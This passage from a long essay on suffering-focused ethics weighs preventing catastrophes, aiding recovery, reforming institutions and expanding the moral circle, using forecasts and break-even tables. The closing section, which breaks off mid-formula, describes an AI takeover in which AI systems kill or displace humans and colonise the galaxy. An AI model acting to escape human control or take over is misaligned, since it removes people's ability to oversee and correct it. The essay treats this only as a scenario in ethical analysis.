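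Newer surveys mostly ask about smaller events or include AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey of May and June 2026, experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, including AI, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

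*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5%, according to the Belfer Center. A war that killed 10 million people would fall far short of ending humanity's expansion, so someone focused on reducing suffering would want to prevent it even if they expected it to make the future only slightly worse.

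The same is true of smaller epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, which the researchers found models could already do. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

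However, screening could also stop a pathogen capable of killing everyone. Whether it reduces suffering overall depends on how many survivable disasters it prevents for each extinction, and on how much each of those disasters would damage the long-term future.

### How much worse a rebuilt civilisation would be

Tomasik guessed that a future in which countries race to build AGI might be worse than a slow and cautious one by "10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%". All but the first are well above the 8 to 25% that Gloor's range requires. But these figures compare a race with no race, and a catastrophe would only raise the chance of a race, which could also happen without one.

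In the table, the cautious future contains one unit of suffering. The table shows how much a catastrophe raises expected suffering in the futures where expansion still happens, depending on how the catastrophe changes the probability of a race. The probabilities are illustrative, since Tomasik gives none.

| Extra suffering in a race | Chance of a race rises from 10% to 50% | From 50% to 75% | From 90% to 100% |
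|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| 100% | 36% | 17% | 5% |
| 1000% | 200% | 42% | 10% |

In the middle column, if a race makes the future 100% worse, the post-catastrophe future is 17% worse. Preventing six survivable catastrophes would then roughly offset the suffering added by preventing one extinction, so prevention is justified if 93% of catastrophes merely delay expansion, but not if only 80% do. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks a race is almost certain anyway. Even if a race makes the future eleven times as bad ("1000% worse"), raising its probability from 90% to 100% makes the expected future only 10% worse.

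So with Gloor's range, Tomasik's guesses are compatible with either verdict. They favour preventing nuclear war more clearly with the superforecasters' q of 1.9%, which most entries in the table exceed. With the experts' numbers for engineered pathogens, only the 200% in the bottom row is high enough to favour prevention.

The arms-race argument also works best for disasters that the major powers survive. A limited nuclear war or a financial collapse could turn existing rivals against each other just as they develop advanced AI. If almost everyone died, those rivalries might disappear along with the states, and the survivors' descendants could take thousands of years to develop AGI. It is much harder to predict whether they would then race. The argument is therefore weakest for the catastrophes most likely to end expansion, where m also has to be largest.

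Gloor assesses a near-total collapse by comparing our present course with a random restart. A restart might produce worse values and politics. It might also spread power more evenly if a lack of fossil fuels slowed progress, although the effect of slower progress on arms races isn't obvious. Gloor thinks things would more likely than not be worse after recovery, but has little confidence in this.

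Tomasik mentions several reasons why they might not be. Perhaps no society can develop advanced technology without a fair amount of peace, in which case any civilisation that reached space would resemble ours. Some political scientists think that oil wealth encourages authoritarian rule, so survivors with less oil might be more democratic, though others dispute this. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that people who rebuilt after a near-extinction and colonised space would have had to learn to cooperate. Tomasik replied that they might keep the peace through authoritarian rule or strong loyalty to their own group, and neither would make them kind to outsiders.

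### Which worlds prevention saves

Trammell observes that averting a catastrophe tends to save a world prone to catastrophe, and this applies especially well to nuclear war. He gives the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, as an example of an effort that disproportionately saves violent worlds.

The selection effect changes a pure negative utilitarian's verdict less than one might expect. Prevention changes only the worlds where the war would otherwise have happened, so the comparison is between a violent world with the war and the same world without it. If such worlds contain five times as much suffering as average, the harm from saving them and the benefit from sparing them a worse recovery are both five times as large, so the verdict still depends on m and q.

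But violence probably brings m closer to 1. A world that narrowly avoided a nuclear war may well fight one later, or have an AI arms race without any war. That puts it in the right-hand column of the table above, where a catastrophe adds little because the race was coming anyway. A later war could also still end expansion, so preventing the first one would have done less for survival than it seemed to. Narrowly avoiding one war therefore has smaller effects in both directions than a lasting change in how states behave, which institutions that prevent war might bring about.

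Pandemics provide weaker evidence than nuclear war about the worlds that avoid them. A natural pandemic, like an asteroid, is little evidence of human character. Even a deliberate release might come from a very small group. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to weaponise anthrax and hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members, but this is very weak evidence of how the rest of humanity would treat animals or digital minds. A large state programme to develop biological weapons would be more worrying evidence. If most of the risk comes from small groups and accidents, the worlds that biosecurity saves should be closer to average than those saved by preventing nuclear war.

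### Helping survivors recover

Some projects aim to help people survive and rebuild after a catastrophe. Gloor considers these worse than prevention because they make space settlement more likely specifically in futures where the catastrophe has already damaged politics and values.

In the test, prevention avoids the damage that m represents, whereas aid to recovery lowers q and leaves m unchanged unless it also improves the rebuilt civilisation. Suppose m is 1.25 and the aid raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90%. Expected suffering after the catastrophe then rises by 12.5%. To offset this, the aid would have to reduce suffering in the rebuilt civilisation by about 11%.

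Tomasik had rejected recovery measures even in 2013, when he still favoured prevention. Disaster shelters and space colonies do nothing to avert the anarchy after a catastrophe, he argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, but they help humans stick around to cause harm on a cosmic scale later. They might even make catastrophes more likely by encouraging people to take more risks. He allowed for rare exceptions where a measure also does a lot to keep society stable during disasters that fall short of extinction. (If humans did die out, another intelligent species might eventually evolve and expand, so even a complete failure to recover would not rule expansion out.)

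Gloor adds that recovery has fewer natural supporters than prevention. Almost everyone wants to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them and their families, but making civilisation more likely to recover several generations afterwards appeals mainly to people with altruistic concern for the long-term future. This weakens, but doesn't remove, the case for supporting recovery as a favour to others.

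Prevention and recovery can be hard to tell apart. Alternative foods, which could feed people if ordinary farming failed, might only speed up a recovery that was going to happen anyway, and Gloor thinks that rebuilding from a higher base could be less risky. One reader of Gloor's essay argued that these foods would mainly stop civilisation from collapsing, in which case they belong with prevention. The same reader argued that if a catastrophe makes people more hostile for a time, faster rebuilding leaves less time for that hostility to fade before they build advanced AI.

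## Better institutions and international cooperation

Better institutions might make wars less likely in general, rather than preventing just one nuclear war, and they would also affect how a surviving civilisation uses its power. Tomasik preferred this kind of work to preventing particular catastrophes even in 2013, when he still thought both were good. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on catastrophes, he wrote that promoting cooperation and global governance had "fewer question marks and shorter causal chains to the ultimate goal".

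Institutions that prevent wars also make human extinction less likely, which is one reason it is unclear whether better institutions would reduce future suffering. Institutions can also affect future suffering through economic growth, compromise between people with different values, and control over space settlement.

### What the reformers want

Tomasik (2013), in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, looks for arrangements that help people with different values strike bargains and keep them. Democracy gives the losers of a dispute an alternative to fighting. Trade makes countries depend on each other, and the rule of law gives each side confidence that a bargain will hold. For relations between states, he borrows three suggestions from the political scientist Robert Keohane: set clear rules with monitoring and known penalties, keep standing institutions so that each new negotiation is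 easier, and assure everyone that they will keep dealing with each other. Ultimately he hopes for a world government that could enforce agreements between nations. He also likes much smaller projects, such as a programme that brought together young scholars and policymakers from India and Pakistan in the 1990s, until visa problems ended it.

Other suffering-focused writers concentrate on domestic politics. In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding (2022) treats cooperation as a proxy for less future suffering, since large conflicts cause suffering directly and use up resources and goodwill that moral progress needs. He favours parliamentary government and proportional representation, in which parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes. On political reform, Baumann (2020) worries most about polarisation and malevolent leaders. He adds that it is often unclear whether a proposed reform is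 an improvement, and that experts still disagree about which voting method is best.

Classical utilitarians want much the same things, and one of their main reasons is that these make human survival more likely. *New problem profile* (2017), from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, uses the invasion of Iraq as an example of the harm that bad decisions by powerful institutions can do. *Improving institutional decision-making* (Whittlestone, 2017), also written for 80,000 Hours, points out that our institutions look much like those that failed before the two world wars, although the worst disasters they must now prevent are several orders of magnitude larger.

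### Fewer wars

This route has the best evidence. Democracies rarely fight each other, though critics question whether democracy is the cause. Vinding cites Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021), who calculated that a hidden factor could explain the pattern only if it were 47 times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs. He also cites Leblang and Chan (2003), who found that democracies with proportional representation are involved in significantly fewer wars than other democracies.

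Neither result is much evidence about the wars that could end expansion. Those would probably involve nuclear powers that are not all democracies, and Baumann thinks reformers in the West are badly placed to improve China's political system. Vinding also notes that war deaths roughly follow a power law, so a few enormous wars account for most of them. A country could halve the number of small wars it fights without changing its chance of fighting a war that kills everyone.

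Better institutions have mixed value for a suffering-focused agent, as does preventing nuclear war directly, because some of the wars avoided would have ended human expansion. But institutions have the advantage of addressing the causes of war, so the futures they save should be more cooperative.

Reform can also backfire. In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik supposes a 35% chance that efforts to promote cooperation reduce it instead, for instance because activists push for nuclear policy changes that upset mutual deterrence.

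### Growth and the date of expansion

Tomasik's essay on catastrophes quotes a summary of *Why Nations Fail* (2012), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that "inclusive" institutions, where many people take part in governing, allow the innovation that sustains growth. They argue that "extractive" institutions, which serve a small group, can produce growth only in countries still catching up. If this is right, better institutions should bring spacefaring technology sooner, and might bring it to a civilisation that would otherwise stagnate for good.

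However, rivalry also speeds up technological development. Tomasik expects that another cold war would accelerate the development of artificial general intelligence, much as the Space Race expanded scientific education. More peaceful institutions could therefore slow some of the technologies that matter most for expansion. None of these writers estimates the net effect.

A change in the date of expansion matters very little in itself. Suppose better institutions made the world 20% richer than it would otherwise have been. At 2% growth a year, that puts it about nine years ahead. If a settled civilisation then lasts ten billion years, a figure Tomasik takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, nine more years add about one part in a billion to total suffering. To remove even 1% of the total, a delay would have to last a hundred million years. (A delay also puts some distant galaxies out of reach,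 because the universe is expanding, but on human timescales that loss is tiny as well.)

The risk of extinction during a delay can matter far more than the delay itself. If a civilisation confined to Earth faces a 1% risk of extinction each century, waiting a thousand years lowers its chance of ever expanding by almost 10%. This reduces expected suffering by about a million times as much as the delay does directly. So growth adds suffering mainly if it shortens a dangerous period or ends a permanent stagnation. If new technology creates dangers faster than people learn to manage them, growth makes expansion less likely. It is defensible to withhold judgment on whether growth makes expansion more or less likely, though most longtermists who favour growth presumably think it helps survival.

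### Compromise

Better institutions and international cooperation might let people who care about suffering get some of what they want without having to win control of the future. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik) gives an example in which deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of controlling the future. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. But the ecologists care most about large, majestic animals and species diversity, while the welfarists care about the number of suffering creatures. If they agree to remove most of the wild animals that the ecologists value least, each side might get 60 for certain.

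Bargains like this reflect power, as Tomasik admits, so a small movement gets a small share. Beings who can neither vote nor fight get nothing unless somebody bargains for them. Democracies fit this pattern fairly well. Vinding reports that they tend to have better animal protection laws than autocracies, but every country still allows factory farms. In Switzerland, campaigners collected the 100,000 signatures needed to force a national vote on banning factory farming, but voters rejected the ban in 2022.

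Some proposed reforms would give such beings political representation. Vinding describes a proposal by the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane for a randomly selected citizens' assembly to appoint dedicated representatives of non-human animals. Something similar could be done for digital minds if people came to believe that these minds can suffer.

In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, Tomasik estimates the benefit of compromise between two superpowers racing to build advanced AI. He supposes that the future contains X units of suffering if one wins and 1.02X if the other does, which averages 1.01X at even odds. A compromise is assumed to lower this to 1.009X, a reduction of about one part in a thousand. He then multiplies by the chances that humans build such an AI, that it takes on human values and keeps them, that nations would otherwise compete, and that fifty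 million people working for two hundred years could turn the competition into cooperation. He estimates that all this work would reduce expected suffering by only about 1.5 parts in ten billion, given that humanity survives non-AI risks.

Tomasik chose conservatively low inputs, and he warns that most of the benefit probably lies in scenarios he left out. But he also held the chance of surviving those other risks fixed at 40%. If the same effort raised that chance by more than six in a hundred billion, it would add more suffering than this compromise removes, and fifty million people working for peace would surely raise it by more than that. A low estimate of the benefit is cautious only when there is no side effect for the benefit to outweigh, so a suffering reducer cannot use this lower bound to judge whether promoting cooperation is good.

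### Rules for settling space

Institutions could also decide who may settle space, when, and on what terms. A suffering reducer might want them to ban seeding planets with wildlife, or to set welfare standards for the computations that settlers run.

Tomasik argues that the easiest time to agree on such terms is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is about 110 million light-years across. If representatives later met at its centre, a single round of sending delegates and returning decisions would take 110 million years. Even within the Milky Way, a round would take about 100,000 years. Distant settlers might also destroy any inspectors. Before launch, the parties could divide up the reachable universe or agree on one mixture of values for every probe to carry. Tomasik thinks a shared mixture would remove the temptation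 to grab more than one's share.

Rules on space expansion would have to bind everyone who could launch a probe, because one unauthorised launch might be enough to settle a galaxy. Enforcing them would need extensive surveillance and a strong central authority, which would also help prevent catastrophes and so make human survival more likely. In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, Tomasik says that surveillance and greater government power probably make space colonisation more likely for this reason, and that people who put suffering first may feel ambivalent about them.

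There is little evidence about how well such rules would work. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, which also discourages seeding them with life. It does not mention the welfare of animals or digital minds. Terms on welfare look much more promising than delay, which would have to last an extremely long time to matter directly. A permanent ban on settlement would matter, but classical utilitarians would fight it. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide gives almost the same case as an example of wasted effort, in which one group lobbies governments against space exploration, another lobbies for it, and their efforts cancel out.

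Coordinated slowing of AI development raises the same issues much sooner. Tomasik expects international cooperation to slow or avert AI arms races, giving humanity more time to improve its institutions before making irrevocable decisions about the galaxy, but he warns in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that publicising the idea of a race might accelerate it. In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), Vinding says it is highly uncertain, on virtually any impartial view, whether any realistic pause would be beneficial. The Center for Reducing Suffering says that slowing or pausing development "raises difficult questions" and that governance proposals involve tradeoffs in feasibility and enforcement. A ten-year pause would prevent almost no suffering just by postponing expansion. Its value to a suffering reducer depends on whether people use those years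 to build better safeguards, and on whether the pause makes human survival more likely.

### One reform, four routes

Suppose a large nuclear-armed democracy replaces winner-takes-all elections with proportional representation. For an illustrative calculation, assume a 90% chance of survival and use the previous section's expert forecasts of about 7.5% for a nuclear war that civilisation survives and 0.55% for one that causes extinction. If the reform cuts both risks by a twentieth, survival becomes about 0.03% more likely, and about 0.4% of surviving futures no longer include a nuclear war.

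If such a war would have made the future 17% worse by encouraging an AI race, conditional suffering falls by 0.07%. A sceptic who thinks the race is almost certain anyway might put the damage at 5%, in which case suffering falls by only 0.02%. The other entries in the table are guesses.

| Route | Rise in the chance of expansion (a) | Fall in conditional suffering (b), favourable case | Fall in conditional suffering (b), sceptical case |
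|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wars | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Growth | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Rules for settling space | 0 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Total | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

By the break-even formula, conditional suffering must fall by about 0.05%. The reform therefore lowers expected suffering by about 0.09% in the favourable case and raises it by about 0.02% in the sceptical one. But the sceptical result is fragile. If the futures that the reform saves contain half as much suffering as average, because greater cooperation saved them, the break-even point drops to 0.025% and the reform slightly lowers expected suffering in that case too.

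No study could detect effects this small. But suffering reducers can still favour the reforms that most encourage compromise and improve the terms of settlement, since these can reduce how much suffering there would be if humanity survives, without making survival much more likely.

### Capable institutions with indifferent values

All of this assumes that better institutions reduce conditional suffering, and they might not. Effective Thesis' *Improving Institutional Decision-making* describes the quality of an institution's decisions as depending on how altruistic its motives are and how competent it is. A reform that improves only competence helps an institution do more of whatever it already does. Baumann concedes in a footnote that a response that is effective by the standards of average values may still be bad from a suffering-focused perspective if most people don't care about all sentient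 beings. He suggests that this may be a reason to work on values instead of political efficiency.

Futarchy, a system of government that Robin Hanson proposed, illustrates the worry. Voters choose a measure of national welfare, and betting markets select the policies that would raise it most. The markets would favour cheap ways to reduce animal suffering if the measure included it. Otherwise, they would select crueller farming methods whenever these raised the measure, and would do so more reliably than a muddled parliament would.

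The objection is weaker where suffering serves no purpose. Vinding points out that most people lean at least slightly towards reducing others' suffering and few want to increase it. Competent institutions should therefore prevent suffering that is easy to avoid, such as that caused by an accident nobody foresaw or a war both sides would rather not fight. They are much less likely to end suffering that makes something cheaper, which could include the suffering of digital workers.

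Stable democracies also help keep cruel rulers out of power, but a world government strong enough to enforce every bargain would attract dictators, and one who seized it might hold it permanently. Baumann doubts that totalitarian rule is necessarily a large s-risk, because the danger may come mostly from extremist ideologies that make conflict worse. Still, institutions can last a very long time, which is welcome only if they are good. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gives the example of Iceland's parliament, which was founded in 930 and met regularly for nearly a thousand years. The Center for Reducing Suffering recommends reforms such as stronger checks and balances, and expiry dates and compulsory reviews for policies, which would make it easier to undo a mistake before anyone carries it into space.

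## Moral circle expansion

Baumann suggests moral circle expansion as one way to work on values. This means trying to extend moral concern to beings now left out, such as animals and possible digital minds. Classical utilitarians have as much reason to want this as suffering reducers do, since minds that nobody cares about are unlikely to be happy.

Wider concern might make people work harder to prevent extinction or fight fewer wars, and either would make survival more likely. It might also change how many minds a surviving civilisation creates, which would affect conditional suffering even if the chance of survival stayed the same.

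### The case for wider concern

Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue that future people could treat artificial beings much as farmers now treat chickens. A civilisation building on a galactic scale might create sentient workers for the job and use other sentient programs for entertainment or experiments. This could happen without anyone being cruel, because the beings might be so unlike humans that people failed to notice they could suffer.

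Anthis and Paez think people are unlikely to withdraw moral concern from groups that already have it, such as women or children. They worry more that the moral circle will stop growing before it includes every sentient being, and that an advanced AI might then permanently lock in society's values. Relying on intuition, one advocate estimates a 5% to 30% chance that moral concern will never extend to all sentient beings.

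There is some historical reason to think that campaigners can expand the moral circle. Anthis and Paez credit the end of the British slave trade mainly to a moral movement, because the trade was still highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the trade, also helped to found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals.

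People often express concern for animals without acting on it. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has hardly changed from 5 or 6% since 1999. The moral circle seems to be growing in some societies if measured by what people say, but it has clearly shrunk if measured by what they do, since more than 100 billion animals are now on factory farms.

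*The hidden complexities of "moral circles"* warns that the term is ambiguous for this sort of reason, and argues that attitudes matter more than present behaviour for the far future. A rich civilisation could act on even mild concern at little cost. That is plausible for animals if cultivated meat becomes cheap. One commenter on the forum post *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* expects tasty, affordable plant-based meat to help farmed animals more than persuasion will. For digital minds, the equivalent would be software that does the same work without feeling anything, but nobody knows whether that will be possible.

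### More effort against extinction

People who start to care about future generations or digital minds also start to see extinction as a greater loss. Newberry estimates that the Milky Way could hold a billion times as many lives if minds can run on computers. For someone who begins to count such minds and expects them to be happy, the loss from extinction grows by the same factor.

Wider moral concern could also make extinction prevention more attractive by making the future better. In MacAskill's model, if it raises Flourishing from 10% to 11%, each extra percentage point of survival is worth a tenth more.

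Efforts to prevent extinction won't grow anything like a billionfold, and may not grow by even a tenth. Most people and governments already have ordinary reasons to prevent wars and epidemics. A change in the perceived stakes mainly affects the few people who choose projects by estimating the value of the far future. One effective altruist set out both arguments but called them speculative, and changed their own priorities only slightly, partly because they suspected that equally good arguments exist for many other causes.

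It is possible to put a rough ceiling on this side effect. The expert forecasts used earlier imply that preventing every extinction from nuclear war or pathogens would raise the chance of survival by 1.6 percentage points. Suppose wider concern somehow led people to prevent them all, and survival rose from 90% to 91.6%. Conditional suffering would then have to fall by 1.7% to make up for it. If wider concern removed only a hundredth of that risk, a fall of 0.02% would be enough. (This leaves out extinction caused by AI, which might not stop expansion at all.)

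Work against extinction may also expand the moral circle. Campaigners ask people to think about future generations and whatever kinds of minds come after us, which might widen their concern. Careful development of AI might also leave more time for moral progress before anyone locks in a set of values. The same effective altruist found the first argument slightly more credible than the arguments that wider concern leads to work against extinction. If it is right, suffering reducers have a small extra reason to welcome extinction prevention.

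### Wanting more of the beings people care about

A more serious worry is that people who care about a kind of being may want more of them to exist. Vinding, in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, quotes Tomasik's warning that "more compassion by itself could increase suffering". Most people who care about wild animals conclude that we should preserve their habitats, although many animals there die painfully. People who came to care about digital minds might likewise want to settle space and create as many happy minds as possible, at the risk of creating miserable ones too.

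Vinding points out that many classical utilitarians include animals in their moral circle and still approve of breeding them for food, provided the animals' lives are good on balance. Some even think that most lives on factory farms might meet this condition. Vinding therefore sees a low but significant chance that certain beings would suffer less if nobody cared about them, because fewer people would try to bring them into existence.

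Concern can also extend to things that don't feel anything, such as ecosystems. Anthis and Paez acknowledge that a community that cares about both ecosystems and the animals in them may have to choose between conserving nature and relieving suffering. If the community chose conservation and later settled other planets, it might take wildlife with it.

The numbers could be much larger for digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses mass-produced minds that might have superhumanly strong claims to resources because they could collectively benefit enormously. Someone who accepted those claims would have a reason to give such minds a great deal of energy and computing power, and quite possibly to make more of them.

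Vinding uses a numerical example to show how much suffering an apparently strict moral rule can permit. He compares a rule that forbids creating a single instance of the worst forms of suffering, whatever happiness comes with it, with one that permits a day of such suffering for every ten years of the most sublime happiness. The example supposes that we settle space and create 10³⁰ beings who each live for a hundred years.

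1. Together they live for 10³² years.
2. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so the second rule permits roughly one day of extreme suffering in every 3,650.
3. That comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁸ years of extreme suffering.
4. If the rule demanded 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of suffering, it would still permit 2.7 × 10¹³ years, or about 270 billion hundred-year lives with no relief at all.

A rate of 3,650 to one would probably count as downside-focused by Gloor's rough guess, but someone who used it could still approve of a future containing 10²⁸ years of torment.

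However, an exchange rate limits how much suffering someone will accept and doesn't predict how much will occur. A person who would accept one terrible day in ten years would much rather have none, and would presumably work to prevent it. People who don't care about digital minds at all have no such limit for them. The example is therefore a strong argument for thinking carefully about exchange rates, but it doesn't show whether a civilisation that cares about digital minds would produce more suffering than an indifferent one.

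That depends on the number of minds and the average suffering per mind. The table shows how conditional suffering changes if wider concern increases the number of minds but reduces the average suffering.

| Number of minds | Suffering per mind falls by 25% | Falls by 50% | Falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −25% | −50% | −90% |
| 1.5 times as many | +12.5% | −25% | −85% |
| 3 times as many | +125% | +50% | −70% |
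| 10 times as many | +650% | +400% | 0 |

Which row applies depends on what settlers would otherwise do with their resources. If they would use every star they reached to power sentient computation anyway, concern for digital minds couldn't add many more of them and would mostly affect how people treated them. If they would leave most stars unused, or run non-sentient software, such concern could multiply the number of digital minds many times over.

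*Digital minds are most of what matters* gives a reason to doubt the bottom rows. Humans have a long record of caring about existing beings, but not about merely possible ones. If respect for sentient life required people to spend everything they had on future digital minds, they would probably weaken the norm or stop creating such minds. Anyone who accepts the Asymmetry also distinguishes between existing and merely possible beings when the lives in question are happy.

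Another danger, which Anthis and Paez mention, is that someone might build computers designed to suffer as much as possible, for revenge or blackmail. Such blackmail works only against people who care about the victims, so wider moral concern gives blackmailers more targets.

### Fewer wars

Trammell thinks moral circle expansion might make extinction less likely in the long run, because people who cared about more beings would fight fewer wars. The psychology research that Anthis and Paez review offers some support. People who rank humans far above animals also tend to be more hostile to human outgroups, and people who like some groups to dominate others tend to be more prejudiced against both animals and human outgroups. In another line of research, people who score high on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire about how much moral concern various beings deserve, tend to be more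 willing to sacrifice their own interests and their group's to help others.

These correlations between individuals' attitudes don't show that teaching someone to care about chickens makes them less hostile to foreigners, let alone that it would make governments fight less. On the scale, respondents put family and friends first and villains last, below even plants. Governments at war usually portray their enemies as villains, so a wider moral circle may not protect those enemies.

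A large moral circle doesn't guarantee tolerance either. *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* observes that religious fundamentalists who want to impose their morality on everyone have, in one sense, a very large moral circle.

If moral circle expansion prevents wars, the futures it saves should be better than average, as with better institutions. If it made survival 0.03% more likely and the extra futures contained half the usual suffering, the break-even point would be 0.015%. For a suffering reducer, moral circle expansion is about the least worrying way to make survival more likely.

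The same research does not settle the previous objection, because it measures whose welfare people care about, and someone who gives pigs a high score might want more pigs or fewer. A more direct test would have some participants read about the possible suffering of digital minds, then ask all participants how many such minds a future civilisation should create and how bad human extinction would be. A second version could describe happy digital minds instead. If people wanted fewer minds after reading the first text and more after reading the second, campaigners would know that the content of their message mattered as much as how many beings it covered.

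### Concern for suffering and the race to settle space

Concern focused on suffering could reduce support for creating new minds. *The Moral Circle, Suffering, and Artificial Suffering* describes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that could lead to artificial consciousness. Metzinger fears "a second explosion of conscious suffering"; the first began when evolution produced complex nervous systems. People who share this fear may also have doubts about settling space, in which case promoting their view would make space settlement slightly less likely.

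But only people who have these doubts will hold back. Tomasik expects others to keep developing the technology whatever suffering reducers do. He expects that those others will eventually hold most of the world's power and will strongly want to colonise space.

Some effective altruists have turned this into a general argument about selection. Suppose two groups are competing for the same stars, and both value happiness but only one also counts suffering as bad. That group has to spend time and resources making sure that its computations don't suffer and that it doesn't blunder into terrible conflicts. Its rival can just expand, so it ends up with more of the stars. Something similar could happen inside a single group, where the members who keep urging caution gradually lose influence. If this is right, those who control the most space will be the least concerned about suffering.

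One reply is that the cautious group could expand first and settle its ethical questions later. Defenders of the argument answer that some precautions can't be postponed. A group needs a plan for avoiding conflict before it meets a hostile rival, and during the expansion it may need to rely on computations that suffer.

How much a delay matters depends on where the rivals start. If two groups leave Earth a century apart and travel at the same speed, the first reaches every star before the second. If they start from planets thousands of light-years apart, the same delay moves the border between them by only about fifty light-years, in a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. The selection argument is therefore much stronger for competition among humans and their descendants than for competition with aliens.

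*Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* describes a similar process on Earth. Religions that treat life as sacred often encourage large families, while antinatalists, who think it wrong to create new lives, generally have no children. The post also cites a computer simulation in which groups that favoured their own members tended to outcompete groups that cooperated with everyone. A commenter replied that simple simulated agents are a poor guide to real societies, which also face strong pressures to cooperate.

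Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They think future agents will probably value things we value or are neutral about, and are very unlikely to value what we consider bad. If those agents are powerful enough to get what they want, the result should be good on many moral views. This is much less reassuring to someone focused on suffering, because the winners in the selection argument give no weight to avoiding suffering, even though they don't want it.

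Strong selection would also weaken the case for promoting concern today. The concern might disappear before settlement begins, but if it had helped prevent extinction, that side effect would last. The effective altruist who developed the argument instead concludes that people should work on s-risks now because later decision-makers will neglect them, but is deeply uncertain about how strong the selection would be. Whatever its strength, selection adds a reason to agree on rules for settling space before anyone launches, so that groups aren't disadvantaged by being careful.

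### Widening concern and deepening it

Despite these risks, Vinding considers generic moral circle expansion "quite beneficial in expectation". But he thinks promoting suffering-focused values would do more good and be significantly less likely to backfire, and that doing both would be better still. People who care deeply about suffering but only in humans ignore most sentient beings, and people who care about all sentient beings but lack that deep concern for suffering can accept a vast amount of torment in exchange for a larger and happier population.

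The table above helps explain why Vinding ranks them this way. Wider concern should reduce suffering per mind, but it may also increase the number of minds. Concern for suffering also reduces suffering per mind, and it gives people a reason to be careful about adding more minds, so it is harder to see how it could increase total suffering.

Longtermists do not all support promoting suffering-focused values. A classical utilitarian who expects the future to be good will see it as a campaign for a smaller future, and may fund an opposing campaign. Anthis and Paez cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues against prioritizing changes to long-term values partly because such contests may be zero-sum. Promoting values is still very tempting, because a small movement can double its membership far more easily than anyone can halve the risk of extinction, but every other small movement can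 reason the same way.

Moral circle expansion avoids most of this conflict because few people want to keep their moral circle small. Suffering reducers can also choose which forms to support. A campaign against the mistreatment of farmed animals teaches people to object to suffering, while one that celebrates abundant wildlife may teach them to want more wildlife. Anthis and Paez suggest campaigning for the legal personhood of animals, which might affect few animals at first but could make it easier to give artificial beings the same status. This kind of legal protection covers how people treat existing beings and doesn't oblige anyone to create more.

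Vinding (2023), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues that most people would agree to prevent intense suffering if doing so required almost no sacrifice. A suffering reducer could therefore ask for something modest, such as a rule against creating minds that might suffer terribly until we know how to prevent it. A classical utilitarian could accept that rule without giving up hope of a large future, because a short delay matters so little on a cosmic scale. Metzinger's moratorium is close to such a rule, since it would expire in 2050 and people could then create happy digital minds.

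## Aligning AI with human intentions

A moratorium like Metzinger's binds people, so it would do little good if they lost control of the AI systems they build. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals humans intend. Classical utilitarians support this work mainly because a misaligned AI might kill everyone. Suffering reducers also have reason to support it, because an AI indifferent to suffering could cause a great deal of it.

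Saving humanity from AI affects expansion into space differently from saving it from a pandemic. A pathogen that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle space, but an AI that did so could still settle it. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects that a rogue AI in control of Earth would colonise the galaxy, because matter and energy from other stars would help with almost any ambitious goal. Preventing an AI takeover might therefore barely change the chance of expansion and mostly affect who carries it out. Tomasik leaves open whether a rogue AI would cause more suffering than the alternatives.

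### Comparing AI-run and human-run expansion

In a takeover, AI systems kill humans or permanently displace them. Let D be the suffering expected from an expansion that humans control, and suppose that an expansion run by AI after a takeover contains k times as much. (The earlier k compared the futures an intervention saves with those that would have happened anyway.) Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control removes 0.01 × kD of expected suffering and adds 0.01 × D. The change is

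0.01 × (1 − k) × D

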